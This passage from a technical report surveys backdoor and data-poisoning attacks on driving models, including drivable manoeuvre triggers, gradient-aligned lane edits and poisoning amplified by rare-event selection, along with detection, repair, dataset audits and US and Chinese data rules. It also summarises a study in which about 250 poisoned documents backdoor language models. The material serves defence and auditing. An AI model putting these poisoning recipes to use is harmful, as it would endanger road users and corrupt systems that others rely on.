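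Attackers can also poison LiDAR data without mislabeling it. In *Mirage* (2026), the attacker adds scans of objects carrying a special patch and keeps their true labels and boxes. A detector trained on this data then misclassifies objects that carry the patch. Checking labels against objects is unlikely to expose this attack, because the labels are correct.

### A trigger that another car can drive

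The trigger for a backdoor in a trajectory predictor can be a manoeuvre. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023) describes an attacker who can add examples to the training data but knows nothing about the victim's model. The attacker prepares the examples with a surrogate predictor.

The attacker takes a recorded scene and picks the car closest to the ego vehicle. A search like those used in test-time attacks makes small changes to that car's past path, within the limits of the kinematic bicycle model, so that a real driver could follow the altered path. This path is the trigger, and the attacker pairs it with a false future, such as a turn towards the ego vehicle.

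That future would look wrong on the original map because the car would leave its lane for no reason. The attacker therefore bends the lanes in the stored scene until the false future stays on the road and points along the lane, so a reviewer sees a car following a curve. According to the paper, this disguise also keeps the triggering motion from being directly visible in the training set, so a search for odd past paths would miss it.

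The altered road must also teach the model the right false lesson. Each training example pushes the model's internal numbers in some direction, called the gradient. Let *g*ₐ be the push that would make the model answer the trigger with the false future, and *g*ₜ the push that the altered training data actually gives. The attacker adjusts the lanes to reduce

*A* = 1 − (*g*ₜ · *g*ₐ) / (|*g*ₜ| |*g*ₐ|).

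*A* is 0 when the two pushes point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. When *A* is low, ordinary training on plausible-looking scenes moves the model towards the backdoor. This technique is called gradient alignment. The pushes change as a model learns, so the attacker retrains the surrogate several times during the process.

Finally, the attacker adds the altered scenes to the training set, where they make up 5% of the examples. At that proportion, choosing the scenes that influence the model most raised the attack's success rate against one predictor, LaneGCN, from 71% to 89%.

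### Measuring success when the output is a path

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues adapted two standard backdoor measures to paths. Both compare the backdoored model's error *e*ᵦ with the error *e*₀ of a clean model on the same example, using either ADE or final displacement error (FDE):

- tCA, or trajectory clean accuracy, is the share of ordinary examples where *e*ᵦ − *e*₀ is less than 0.5 metres.
- tASR, or trajectory attack success rate, is the share of triggered examples where *e*ᵦ − *e*₀ is more than 1 metre.

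If the clean model is off by 0.7 metres on an ordinary example and the backdoored model by 0.9, the example counts as correct. If the clean model is off by 0.8 metres with the trigger present and the backdoored model by 3.4, the attack counts as successful. The 1-metre threshold is again the space on each side of a car in the middle of its lane. Because both models receive the same trigger, tASR excludes errors that the manoeuvre would also cause in a clean model.

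HiVT, the most accurate of the predictors tested on the Argoverse traffic dataset, had a clean accuracy of 95.3% and an attack success rate of 91.1%, both measured by average displacement error (ADE). Its ADE rose from 0.66 to 0.75 metres on ordinary examples and was 3.67 metres on triggered ones.

This was the attacker's best result. Across all the models and surrogates, success ranged from 74% to 91% and clean accuracy from 73% to 95%. MMTransformer's ordinary error roughly doubled with every surrogate, from 0.70 metres to between 1.39 and 1.56 metres. A developer with an earlier version for comparison would notice the increase.

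Both measures have limitations. A clean accuracy of 95.3% still means about one ordinary forecast in 21 got worse by half a metre or more. Both require a clean model for comparison, which a developer with poisoned data may not have. tASR, like ADE, ignores the direction of an error. A tester should also record how close the forecast comes to the attacker's intended path and whether the planner reacts.

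For all four Argoverse models, the study reports the same success rates, to two decimal places, with one to four attacking cars as at poisoning rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The 5% results match the main table. At least one of the two sets is probably a mistake, so neither is good evidence of how the attack scales.

### Positions, braking and combined manoeuvres

Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, used simpler, hand-designed triggers. In their attack, one car's behaviour changes the forecast for another car, the target. They trained the Autobot predictor on nuScenes and measured how far its forecasts fell from the attacker's false path, so a small distance means the backdoor worked. The clean model's normal average displacement error (ADE) was 3.5 metres.

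A car's position alone made a poor trigger. With a car at a fixed distance ahead of the target and 10% of the data poisoned, forecasts missed the false path by 5.6 metres on average. With 30% poisoned, the average miss fell to about 3.4 metres, but the normal error rose to 3.9 metres. The researchers attribute this to the many cars already in the dataset that hold the same position while their neighbours behave normally. Drivers who happened to be in that position would also set off the trigger unintentionally.

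Braking at a random position worked less well. Forecasts missed the false path by 6.4 metres at 10% poisoning. At 30%, they missed it by 4.1 metres, but the normal error had risen above 5 metres. A fixed pattern of slowing, speeding up and slowing again was easier for the model to learn, but the attacker would have to drive it at set speeds. Copying another car's movements also worked well, though it needs close coordination in traffic.

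Braking at a chosen position, which combined the two weak triggers, was a strong trigger. With 5% of the training data poisoned, triggered forecasts came about as close to the false path as normal forecasts come to the true one. When the false path was a sudden stop, the trigger raised the average forecast error from 3.5 to 6.7 metres. When it was a right turn, the error rose only to 4.6 metres. Poisoning increased the error without the trigger by less than a metre, but that could still be a large increase from 3.5 metres.

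The trigger worked even when the braking car was behind the target, where it should have little influence on the target's driver. Testers should therefore vary the behaviour of cars behind the target as well as those ahead.

Scoring by minADE can hide a backdoor's effect because the metric counts only the predicted path closest to the true one. If the backdoor changes four of five predicted paths and leaves the fifth correct, minADE doesn't change, although the planner may react to the other four.

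### How many examples make 5%

At a 5% poisoning rate, an attacker poisons about 10,300 of the roughly 206,000 training sequences in Argoverse, or about 1,600 of the 32,186 training examples in nuScenes.

These counts overstate the number of encounters an attacker would have to stage. nuScenes yields nearly 50,000 examples across its training, validation and test sets from 1,000 recordings of 20 seconds each, or about 50 per recording. In principle, 32 recordings could supply 1,600 examples if every example contained the trigger.

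Two accomplices could stage Messaoud's combined trigger if one braked while the other really stopped or turned. The recording would be genuine and its labels correct. The accomplices would need to know when and where the recording car was driving, and the dataset's creators would have to keep the footage. Outsiders couldn't stage the attack by Pourkeshavarz and colleagues this way, because it alters the stored road layout.

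A large fleet's training data is much harder to poison through encounters on the road. If a company trains on 100 million examples, poisoning 5% of them means poisoning 5 million. At 50 examples per encounter, the accomplices would need 100,000 encounters, which would take about 27 years at ten a day. A data supplier, a labelling firm or an employee with write access could poison the same share without any encounters on the road.

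The overall rate can still mislead an assessor. Developers often finish training on a smaller, specialised set, where a few thousand poisoned examples can make up 5% of the data. They also select rare situations from fleet data, and because a staged manoeuvre is designed to be rare, it may be more common in the selected data than in the raw recordings. The assessor should calculate the rate separately for each supplier and each training stage.

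Neither prediction study reports an attack below 5%, so they don't establish a safe level. The lane-detection attack worked at 0.55%.

### Attacks on whole driving models since 2025

More recent work has planted backdoors in models that choose the car's actions. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) used the coordinated movements of two cars as the trigger, such as both passing the ego vehicle at once. They poisoned 10% of the training data for driving agents that learn from recorded drives and rewards. In the closed-loop simulator MetaDrive, the trigger made the ego vehicle turn or brake suddenly.

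On the easiest map, the main agent always reached its destination without the trigger. With the trigger, it failed in 90% to 100% of runs when the planted action was a left turn. On the hardest map, the most complicated trigger caused failures in 56% of runs. The agents received tidy descriptions of nearby traffic instead of raw sensor data, so the experiment doesn't show whether a car's own perception would measure the manoeuvre accurately enough.

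The first version of this backdoor was easy to trigger by accident. It was designed to activate when two cars passed, but one was enough, and similar manoeuvres caused failures in 78% to 100% of runs. The researchers reduced this rate to about 10% on the medium and hard maps by adding examples of correct driving during manoeuvres that resembled the trigger. Testing variations on ordinary manoeuvres can therefore expose a crude backdoor, but a careful attacker can remove most of the failures that would reveal it.

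Imitation learning has the same weakness. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) trained models to copy a skilled player of a car-racing game. They added a small coloured patch to some of the images in which the player accelerated and left the recorded actions unchanged. With 2.31% of all images poisoned, the patch made the model accelerate about 96% of the time, up from 31%, while its normal score barely changed.

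The patch's effect depended heavily on timing. The researchers showed the patch 100 times per run. Showing it at random moments lowered the average score only from 833 to 795, but showing it when the model was confident in a different action lowered the score to −4,732. A tester who presents a suspected trigger at random moments may therefore conclude that it is harmless. The researchers inserted the patch directly into the game's image, so the result is weak evidence about physical objects at the roadside.

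In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a video world model, which predicts the next few camera frames and passes its internal representation of the future to a planning model. They inserted an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into four frames of a training clip and left the next four frames as recorded, without the rider. The world model learned to predict that such riders vanish. The planning model was trained only on clean data, but it relied on the world model's prediction of an empty road.

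| Model and input | Rider or object vanishes from the predicted video | Planned path keeps going | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, yellow rider | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Backdoored model, yellow rider | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| Backdoored model, blue-clothed rider | 34.2% | 29.7% | 24.6% |
| Backdoored model, yellow bicycle | 39.9% | 36.8% | 31.4% |

The 86.2% is the end-to-end activation rate, and the clean model's 12.5% is the baseline to subtract from it. Shuai and colleagues read the lower rates for the blue-clothed rider and the yellow bicycle as evidence that the backdoor is specific to its trigger. Those rates are encouraging for a defender, because a tester who didn't know about the yellow rider but tried 20 clips of riders in blue would expect the fault to appear in about five. To be sure the backdoor caused those faults, the tester would need the clean model's rate for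 the same clips, which the study doesn't give.

The backdoored model's normal scores for video quality and path accuracy were slightly better than the clean model's. The stated poisoning rate was 5%, or 1,707 clips in each pass through the data, which is 5% of the training and validation clips combined but about 6% of the 28,130 training clips. The tests covered one open-source system, and the car's actions did not affect what it saw next, so the study reports unsafe plans but no collision rate.

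### Inspecting the data and the model

No single check found every kind of backdoor in these studies.

| Check | What it caught | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Off-road futures | False turns: the off-road share rose from 5% to 9% at 10% poisoning | False braking: the share stayed below 5% |
| Clustering of futures | False turns and braking, with fewer than 200 examples to inspect | Not tested on altered road layouts |
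| Gradient clipping with noise | Little: success against HiVT fell from 91.1% to 88.5% | The two-car trigger still caused failure in every run |
| Smoothing of recorded paths | Planted braking: failures fell from 100% to 21–31% | Planted left turns: failures stayed at 100% |
| Trigger search | 70–100% of gaze and head-pose models classified correctly | Not tested on driving paths |

The easiest first test is to check recorded future paths against the map. Messaoud and colleagues counted those that leave the road, which can reveal a false turn but not a car that brakes in its lane. The attack by Pourkeshavarz and colleagues would pass this check by design, since it moves the road in the data to fit the path. A better check compares each scene's lanes with a separately stored map of the same place. This should reveal bent lanes, although roadworks and old surveys will cause some false alarms.

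The next step is to group similar futures and have people inspect a few from each group. Messaoud and colleagues did this with k-means, a standard clustering method, on about 9,000 examples. If a share *p* of a group is poisoned, the chance that *n* random picks all miss the poisoned examples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In a group that is half poisoned, seven picks bring that chance below 1%. At a 5% poisoning rate, the total to inspect across all groups was fewer than 200 examples.

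That total is less impressive than it sounds, because 90 random picks from the whole dataset, without clustering, would include a poisoned example with 99% probability if 5% of the data were poisoned (1 − 0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 0.99). At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, random inspection would need about 4,600 picks to reach the same probability, so clustering could save far more work.

Recognising a poisoned example is the harder problem, because one car braking looks normal. If 5% of examples are poisoned and a reviewer recognises only one in ten of those, random inspection needs about 920 picks instead of 90. Clustering helps because it puts similar examples side by side, so a reviewer may notice that forty cars brake in the same way whenever another car behaves oddly. Reviewers should therefore see the surrounding traffic as well as the braking car's path, and know which supplier each example came from.

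Gradient-based filtering looks for examples that produce unusually large gradients during training, limits the size of those gradients, and adds random noise to them. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues found that this lowered attack success by only 2.6 to 4.6 percentage points and also reduced accuracy on clean data. Chen and colleagues suggest that their poisoned examples don't produce abnormally large gradients. Attacks that use gradient alignment are even harder to filter, because they spread what the attacker wants the model to learn across examples that look ordinary. A team can still rank examples by gradient size to decide which to inspect first, but finding no unusual gradients is only weak evidence that the data is clean.

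After training, the team can search the model for a trigger. Older tools such as Neural Cleanse take each label in turn and look for the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to every input. A change that is much smaller for one label than for the others suggests a backdoor. This method doesn't work for models that predict paths, because there are infinitely many paths to try.

*Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to avoid this problem for models that output numbers. Its tool, DRMGuard, searches for a small change that makes many different images produce nearly the same output, whatever that output is. On one gaze dataset, it correctly classified 19 of 20 models as clean or backdoored for each of four attacks. On the dataset where it performed worst, it flagged four of ten clean models and missed two of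 ten backdoored ones. A positive result is therefore a reason to investigate the model further, but it does not prove that the model has a backdoor.

DRMGuard would need changes before it could search a predictor for backdoors. In the driving attacks, the false path usually depends on the target's speed and the road, so the triggered outputs don't all match. A tester could instead look for one drivable manoeuvre that shifts forecasts in the same direction across many scenes. The tester should also run this search on a reference model trained only on trusted data. If the manoeuvre shifts both models' forecasts equally, the problem is probably an ordinary weakness to evasion attacks. If it shifts only the suspect model's forecasts, a backdoor is more likely.

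### After a finding

To preserve the evidence, the team should first save the dataset version, the trained model and the record of who supplied and edited each example. It should also stop using that data for new training. It can determine later whether someone planted the pattern or a labelling tool produced it by mistake, because the model learns the same fault either way.

The team should then search for more examples like the one it found, beginning with the same supplier, labeller and upload date. Removing only the examples a reviewer noticed may leave enough to keep the backdoor working, as the 20 images in the lane-detection study suggest. The team should also check any other model that used the data, and any labels that an affected model produced automatically.

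The safest repair is to retrain without the suspect data, starting from a version of the model that predates it. Quicker repairs have mixed results. When Du and colleagues continued training a backdoored gaze model on images that contained the recovered trigger but had correct labels, its error on triggered images fell by 79%. Continuing with clean images alone reduced the error by 73%, so most of the benefit didn't depend on finding the trigger. Fine-pruning, which removes little-used parts of the network, slightly increased the error. In the lane-detection study, fine-pruning either left the backdoor working or weakened it but also damaged normal performance.

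A rule-based check on the model's output gives only partial protection against backdoors. In *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026), a logic layer completely blocked a planted command to go forward and stop at the same time, because the two actions contradict each other. The layer had limited ability to reject planted commands that are legitimate driving actions, such as stopping.

Testers should rerun the original trigger test on the repaired model with variations in timing, speed and position, because a repair may suppress the exact trigger and leave similar ones working. They should compare the repaired model with a clean reference model on the same scenes, then run the worst cases through the planner in a closed-loop test. If they can't find the trigger or identify the affected data, they have no reliable way to show that a repair worked, and the team should rebuild the model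 from data whose origin it can verify.

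## Auditing how driving data is collected and supplied

A team can rebuild a model from trustworthy data only if it knows where each training example came from and who could have changed it since. Developers usually combine recordings from their own fleets with labels, maps and models from other companies, so they don't control much of that history.

### One clip from the road to a software release

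Suppose a fleet car records a 20-second clip of a junction where the stop sign has a sticker on it. The clip goes through seven steps before it influences a car on the road.

| Step | Who can change the clip or its effect | Record to keep | Check that would reveal a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Anyone who stages the scene; anyone with access to the car's computer | Car, time, place and software version, signed in the car | Compare the cameras, LiDAR and motion sensors with one another |
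| Upload | Anyone who controls the connection or the receiving server | A hash on sending and another on arrival | Compare the two hashes |
| Selection | Engineers who write the selection rules; outsiders who guess them | The rule that picked the clip, and the clips it rejected | Rerun the rule on the raw recordings |
| Labelling | Labellers, reviewers and labelling software | The author, time and earlier versions of each label | Have someone else label a sample without seeing the first labels |
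| Storage | Administrators; anyone with a stolen password | A signed list of hashes for each dataset version; an access log | Recompute the hashes from the stored files |
| Training | Engineers who choose the data, code and starting model | Versions of all three, plus the training settings | Retrain from the records and compare behaviour |
| Release | Staff who build and sign updates | A hash of the model that testers approved | Compare it with the model installed in a car |

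A hash is a short, fixed-length number that software computes from a file. Changing one pixel of a video clip gives a completely different hash, and with a modern standard such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A digital signature proves who vouched for the hash.

One hash can cover a whole dataset. Software hashes each clip, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until only one number, the root, remains. For four clips with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄ and hash function *H*, the root is

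*H*( *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄) ).

With 100 million clips, this takes 27 rounds. An auditor who holds the root hash can verify any single clip using 27 other hashes, without downloading the rest of the dataset. Someone outside the storage team should hold the root hash, because an administrator who can edit both the clips and the list of hashes could alter a clip and update the hashes to match.

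Hashes reveal only changes made after the first hash. A staged scene recorded by an uncompromised car still gets a valid signature, and a false label gets a valid hash if the system computes the hash after labelling. The team should also hash the resized images that the model receives, since the lane-detection backdoor described earlier could stay hidden until software shrank the image.

The training step is the hardest to verify. Retraining on the same data rarely reproduces exactly the same model, because parallel processors add numbers in varying order and small differences grow. The auditor therefore has to compare how the released and retrained models behave. If the released model misses signs with stickers and the retrained one detects them, something other than the recorded data probably caused the fault.

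Access logs should record who reads the training data as well as who edits it. Gupta and Passerone include data theft (exfiltration) among their eight kinds of attack. A log of edits would not show that someone had copied the training set, but the thief can use the copy to train a close surrogate of the target model and to find objects rare enough to serve as triggers.

### Selecting rare events

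Most driving is uneventful, so developers search fleet recordings for unusual moments, such as hard braking, and for scenes where the model's confidence was low. An attacker can exploit this by staging such moments.

Let *r* be the share of staged clips in the raw recordings, *k* the chance that the selection rule keeps a staged clip, and *m* the chance that it keeps an ordinary one. The staged share of the selected data is

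*q* = *rk* / (*rk* + (1 − *r*)*m*).

In an illustrative case, 500 of 10 million clips are staged, so the initial poisoning rate *r* is 0.005%. If selection keeps 90% of staged clips (*k*) and 0.1% of ordinary ones (*m*), the selected set contains about 450 staged clips and 10,000 ordinary ones. Its poisoning rate *q* is then 4.3%, about 860 times the initial rate and close to the 5% that the prediction backdoors used.

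The attacker doesn't need to know the rule in detail. Making the ego vehicle brake hard is an obvious way to get a clip noticed. Repeated harassment like that in Denver could fill a dataset with odd behaviour even if the person responsible knew nothing about data poisoning.

One defence is to hold clips for review when too many come from the same place in a short time. If the 500 staged clips came from ten places in one week and the system released only five per place, at most 50 would get through, and the staged share would fall to about 0.5%. The system shouldn't delete the held clips, because a junction with many near misses may simply be dangerous. A patient attacker can defeat the limit by spreading the staging over more places and weeks, though this costs more.

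### Labels, and the mistakes already in them

Ordinary labelling mistakes are common enough to hide deliberate ones. In 2020 Brad Dwyer of Roboflow, a computer-vision company, hand-checked 15,000 images from a widely used Udacity driving dataset and found problems in 4,986 (33%). Kang and colleagues reported in 2022 that about 70% of the validation scenes in Lyft's Level 5 dataset were missing at least one label.

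These figures measure how many images or scenes contain at least one mistake, not what share of labels are wrong. If labellers have an independent 1% chance of missing each object, a scene with 120 objects has about a 70% chance (1 − 0.99¹²⁰) of missing at least one label. An assessor comparing suppliers should ask for the number of errors per object.

Suppose a dataset has 2 million labels, 1% of them wrong by accident, and someone removes the labels from 500 stop signs that have stickers on them. A random check of 10,000 labels would find about 100 ordinary errors, give or take 20. The tampering would add two or three more, too few to notice within that variation.

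Counting errors by group makes the same tampering obvious. If the dataset contains 600 stop signs with stickers, 83% of them now lack a label, and a reviewer who checked 30 would find about 25 without labels. It is hard to know which group to check, but a team can automatically sort errors by object type, size, distance, labeller, supplier and date. It can also run an independently trained detector and list confident detections that have no label. A missing label on a large, unobstructed sign deserves more attention than one on a distant, half-hidden sign, because people make more honest mistakes when signs are hard to see.

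Developers can also limit poisoning by having two people, assigned at random, label each image separately and a third settle disagreements. A dishonest group that does 1% of the labelling will then supply both labels for only about 0.01% of images. A contractor that receives the whole batch can remove this protection by sending every stop sign to the same person, and may pass the work to a subcontractor whose name the developer never learns.

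### When one model labels data for the next

Automatic labelling uses a large model, too slow to run in a car, to label recordings that a smaller model then learns from. This saves a great deal of human work, but it can copy a fault from the large model into the small one.

If the labelling model has a backdoor and misses 95% of stop signs with stickers, a new model trained on its labels learns that a stop sign with a sticker is not a stop sign. If the developer later uses the new model to label data, the fault can persist even after someone has found and deleted the poisoned examples that caused it. Random mistakes are less likely to spread this way, because if the labelling model misses 5% of ordinary signs at random, the 95% it labels correctly outweigh them in training.

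To save effort, many teams have people review only the labels with low confidence scores. This is sensible for ordinary errors, but a sign the model misses completely has no label to score, so nobody reviews it. Reviewing a random 2% of the images would include about 190 of the 9,500 missing labels. Testing can also hide the fault if the same model labelled the test set, because a new model that misses the sign is then scored as correct.

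At least one test set should have only human labels, and no automatic labeller should train on it. Each automatic label should record the version of the model that made it, so that the team can withdraw all the labels from a faulty version at once. A second labelling model helps if it has a different origin, and perhaps uses LiDAR where the first uses cameras. Two models built on the same pretrained network may share a backdoor and agree on the wrong labels.

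### Maps, synthetic scenes and pretrained models

Map suppliers, survey crews and systems that update maps from passing cars can all change a lane line. For each map tile, the developer should keep the supplier's signature and a list of changes from the previous version. The developer should also store the map separately from the recorded scenes, so that someone who bends the lanes in a scene can't also alter the map used to check them.

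Synthetic scenes come from a simulator or an image generator, which usually computes the labels along with the picture, so reviewers have little reason to check the labels by hand. The risk is in the files that many scenes share. If one 3D model of a stop sign appears in 40,000 images, whoever supplied its surface texture has influenced all of them. The developer should hash these shared files, count how many scenes use each one, and regenerate a sample of scenes from the recorded settings to see whether the images match.

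Driving models also often start from a general-purpose vision model trained by another organisation. In *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, a review of 237 papers, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025) conclude that the field has inherited both the strengths and the weaknesses of the models it adopted, such as ResNet-50 and DINOv2. An inherited general weakness to evasion attacks is different from an inherited backdoor.

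A hash that matches the publisher's shows that the download is genuine, but doesn't verify the data used to train the model. Some model file formats can also run code when opened, so the team should use a format that holds only numbers, or open the file on an isolated computer. To look for an inherited fault, the team can train the same driving model from two unrelated starting models and compare the scenes where only one version fails.

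### Evidence from outside driving

Messaoud and colleagues write that industry considers attacks through training data the most relevant kind, and conclude that companies using trajectory prediction should inspect their datasets by hand as standard practice. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations across many industries, who named poisoning more often than any other attack as the one that would affect them most. Their answers show what worried them in 2020, but an assessor can't use them to estimate how often anyone poisons driving data.

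*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that some huge image datasets were distributed as lists of web addresses, so an attacker could buy expired domains on a list and replace the images that later users would download. For $60, the researchers could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

Driving datasets are mostly fixed archives of recordings from the publisher's own cars, so an attacker cannot poison them by buying an expired domain. This attack could still affect a car indirectly, through a pretrained vision model that learned from web images, but the planted fault would have to survive further training on driving data.

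In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues used about 250 documents to plant a backdoor that made language models produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The number of documents needed hardly changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

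The figure of 250 can't be applied to driving. A trigger phrase is identical every time, but a sticker looks different at each distance and in each light, and a manoeuvre never repeats exactly. A model also learns to produce gibberish more easily than it learns to produce a believable false path that depends on the road.

But the finding weakens the reassuring argument that a very large fleet dataset dilutes any attack. The driving studies described earlier varied the poisoning rate on datasets of fixed size, so they can't show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters more. If the number matters more, the earlier estimate of 100,000 staged encounters for a large fleet is far too high. Until someone tests this on driving models, an assessor should report both the share and the number.

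### The US connected-vehicle rule

A rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) bans vehicle software for automated driving or external communication if the supplier has close enough ties to China or Russia, regardless of the software's quality. The software bans begin with model year 2027, and the hardware bans with model year 2030, or January 2029 for parts without a model year. According to a separate BIS summary, the rule covers vehicles under 10,001 pounds and exempts those already on the road.

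DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026) explains that software from before 17 March 2026 is exempt unless a company under Chinese or Russian control maintains or alters it after that date. A developer could therefore lose the exemption by letting such a company patch an old perception model, and probably by letting it retrain one.

It is less clear whether the rule covers training data. Hogan Lovells' *US BIS final rule prohibits imports sales of connected vehicles* says the rule covers software that "directly enables" the driving or communication functions, excluding firmware. That wording seems to include a finished model from a Chinese supplier but not a set of labelled images. A lawyer should confirm this for the dataset in question.

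Carmakers must file a declaration at least 60 days before they first import or sell each model year. In it, they certify that the software does not come from a prohibited source, that they have investigated its supply chain, and that they hold supporting documents. Those documents are a useful starting point for a data audit, but a company can comply fully and still train on poisoned labels from a contractor in a permitted country.

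Otherwise prohibited sales need a specific authorisation, which BIS aims to decide on within 90 days. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reported in June that Ford had applied for one to keep importing its China-built Lincoln Nautilus.

Congress may go further. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), the sponsors of the Connected Vehicle Security Act announced on 3 December 2026 that House and Senate negotiators had reached an agreement. IANS's *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles* (2026) noted the next day that neither chamber had passed the bill. EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026) reports that the House may consider it in the week of 7 December. The House text adds Iran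 and North Korea to the listed countries, bans vehicles designed mainly in those countries from 1 January 2027, and sets penalties of at least $1.5 million.

### China's limits on exporting road data

China restricts the export of vehicle data under guidelines that eight government bodies issued on 30 January 2026. Zhao, Sima and Xu say the guidelines took effect immediately, while Mondaq's *China's 2026 Automotive Data Cross-Border Transfer Guidelines* gives the effective date as 1 July. By either account, they were in force by December.

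A company needs to pass a government security assessment before it exports "important data". The lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *行稳致远*, list the tests for this. Several of them catch ordinary training sets:

- more than 2,000 hours of raw footage of real surroundings, or data generated from it
- more than 10 million raw images, or data generated from them
- training data, labelled or simulated scenes, or driving maps from 100,000 or more vehicles in China
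- footage outside the car in which a face measures at least 32 pixels across its shorter side, or a number plate at least 16

If regulators count video frames as images, one car with six cameras, each recording ten frames a second, passes 10 million images in about 46 hours. Blurring faces and plates would deal with the last test but not the others.

Under the rules, letting someone abroad view data stored in China counts as an export, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data*. An auditor in Germany who logs in to inspect clips in Shanghai may therefore need the assessment first, and the rules forbid splitting the data into smaller batches to avoid it. Sending a team to China or hiring one there is usually easier. Tesla keeps all its Chinese data in the country and opened a training centre in Shanghai in February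 2026, according to 杨 (2026) in *特斯拉中国回应 FSD 上海数据中心“撤离”传闻*.

Supplier records may be restricted too. A May 2026 list from the Beijing municipal government includes large collections of supply-chain data on the components, software and chips in carmakers' key systems.

One exemption helps foreign developers who use Chinese labelling firms. Data collected abroad and sent to China for processing can leave again without an assessment, provided nobody has added personal or important data from China.

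Chinese map data also needs a different integrity check. The guidelines require state-approved processing of coordinates to protect secret locations, and the Beijing list refers to vehicle positions shifted in accordance with the law. A comparison with an independent map may therefore show an offset unrelated to tampering. The auditor should ask which processing the supplier used, allow for it, and then look for lanes that still differ from their neighbours.

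Exporters must keep tamper-proof logs of transfers for at least three years. An auditor can use them to find out when a dataset left China and who sent it, but not whether someone altered it beforehand.

### A one-page audit for a bought-in dataset

The buyer should run these checks before the data enters any shared training store, since removing it later means finding every model that used it. For the relabelling checks in the table, 300 labels per group is a reasonable start. If none of the 300 is wrong, the group's true error rate is below about 1% (at 95% confidence).

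| Subject | Ask the supplier for | Check independently | Hold the data if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Car, sensors, time and place for every clip | Trace 50 random clips back to the raw sensor files | The raw files are missing or don't match |
| Files | A signed list of hashes, sent separately from the data | Recompute every hash on arrival | Any hash differs |
| Selection | The selection rules and the number of clips they rejected | Count rare events by place, date and recording car | A few places or days supply most of them |
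| Human labels | Every labelling firm and subcontractor, with a code for each labeller | Relabel a random sample, plus large and clearly visible objects | Errors cluster by object, labeller or date |
| Automatic labels | The model version behind each label | Compare with human labels and an unrelated model | Nobody can identify the labelling model |
| Maps | The source, version and any coordinate processing | Compare lanes with a separately stored map | Single lanes bend or move without a known cause |
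| Synthetic scenes | Shared files, settings and generator version | Generate a sample again; count scenes per shared file | One file dominates a class of object |
| Poisoning | Results of the supplier's own searches | Inspect samples and clusters of similar futures | Similar unexplained behaviour recurs |
| Effect on the model | Nothing | Train with and without the dataset; test both on trusted scenes | Any group of objects or manoeuvres gets worse |
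| Legal status | Ownership, export approvals and countries of processing | Have a lawyer compare them with current rules | An approval is missing or covers different data |
| Later changes | A contractual duty to report corrections and breaches | Repeat the checks on every new version | The supplier replaces files without a new version number |

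## Choosing and checking defences on the vehicle

Evasion attacks, such as an adversarial patch or a false laser echo, can still fool a model trained only on clean data. Defences on the vehicle make the model harder to fool, clean its input, or limit the harm when it is wrong. Each defence reduces accuracy, adds delay or causes needless braking, and the assessor has to measure these effects along with the protection.

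### Retraining and image cleaning on OpenPilot

In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several defences on two camera models. They used OpenPilot's own model, which estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead, and YOLOv8, which they set up to detect stop signs. For the distance tests, they altered the lead vehicle's pixels in recorded video. Their strongest attack, the gradient-based Auto-PGD, made vehicles within 20 metres seem 34 metres farther away on average.

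Adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images, adds no delay on the road. Image cleaning changes each picture before the model receives it. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, bit-depth reduction rounds brightness to fewer levels, and randomisation randomly resizes the picture, pads it or adds noise. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, can also redraw the picture without the attack.

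The table gives the average distance error in metres. Positive errors make the vehicle seem too far away, and negative ones too close.

| Defence | Auto-PGD, 0–20 m | Auto-PGD, 60–80 m | Random noise, 60–80 m | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 | 8.49 | 0.14 | – |
| Median blurring | 25.57 | 2.20 | −1.89 | about 20 ms |
| Bit-depth reduction | 28.87 | 0.94 | −2.57 | about 20 ms |
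| Randomisation | 5.04 | −21.25 | −24.18 | about 20 ms |
| Diffusion | 4.98 | −3.77 | −5.27 | 1–2 s |
| Adversarial training on mixed attacks | 5.84 | 1.47 | −43.04 | none |

Randomisation worked well at close range but made distant vehicles seem 21 to 24 metres too close under every attack. The same error appeared with random noise, which caused almost no error without the defence, so the defence must be the cause. A car that places a vehicle at 46 metres instead of 70 may brake needlessly. Diffusion had smaller side effects, but a car at 30 m/s travels 30 to 60 metres in the time diffusion takes to repair one image.

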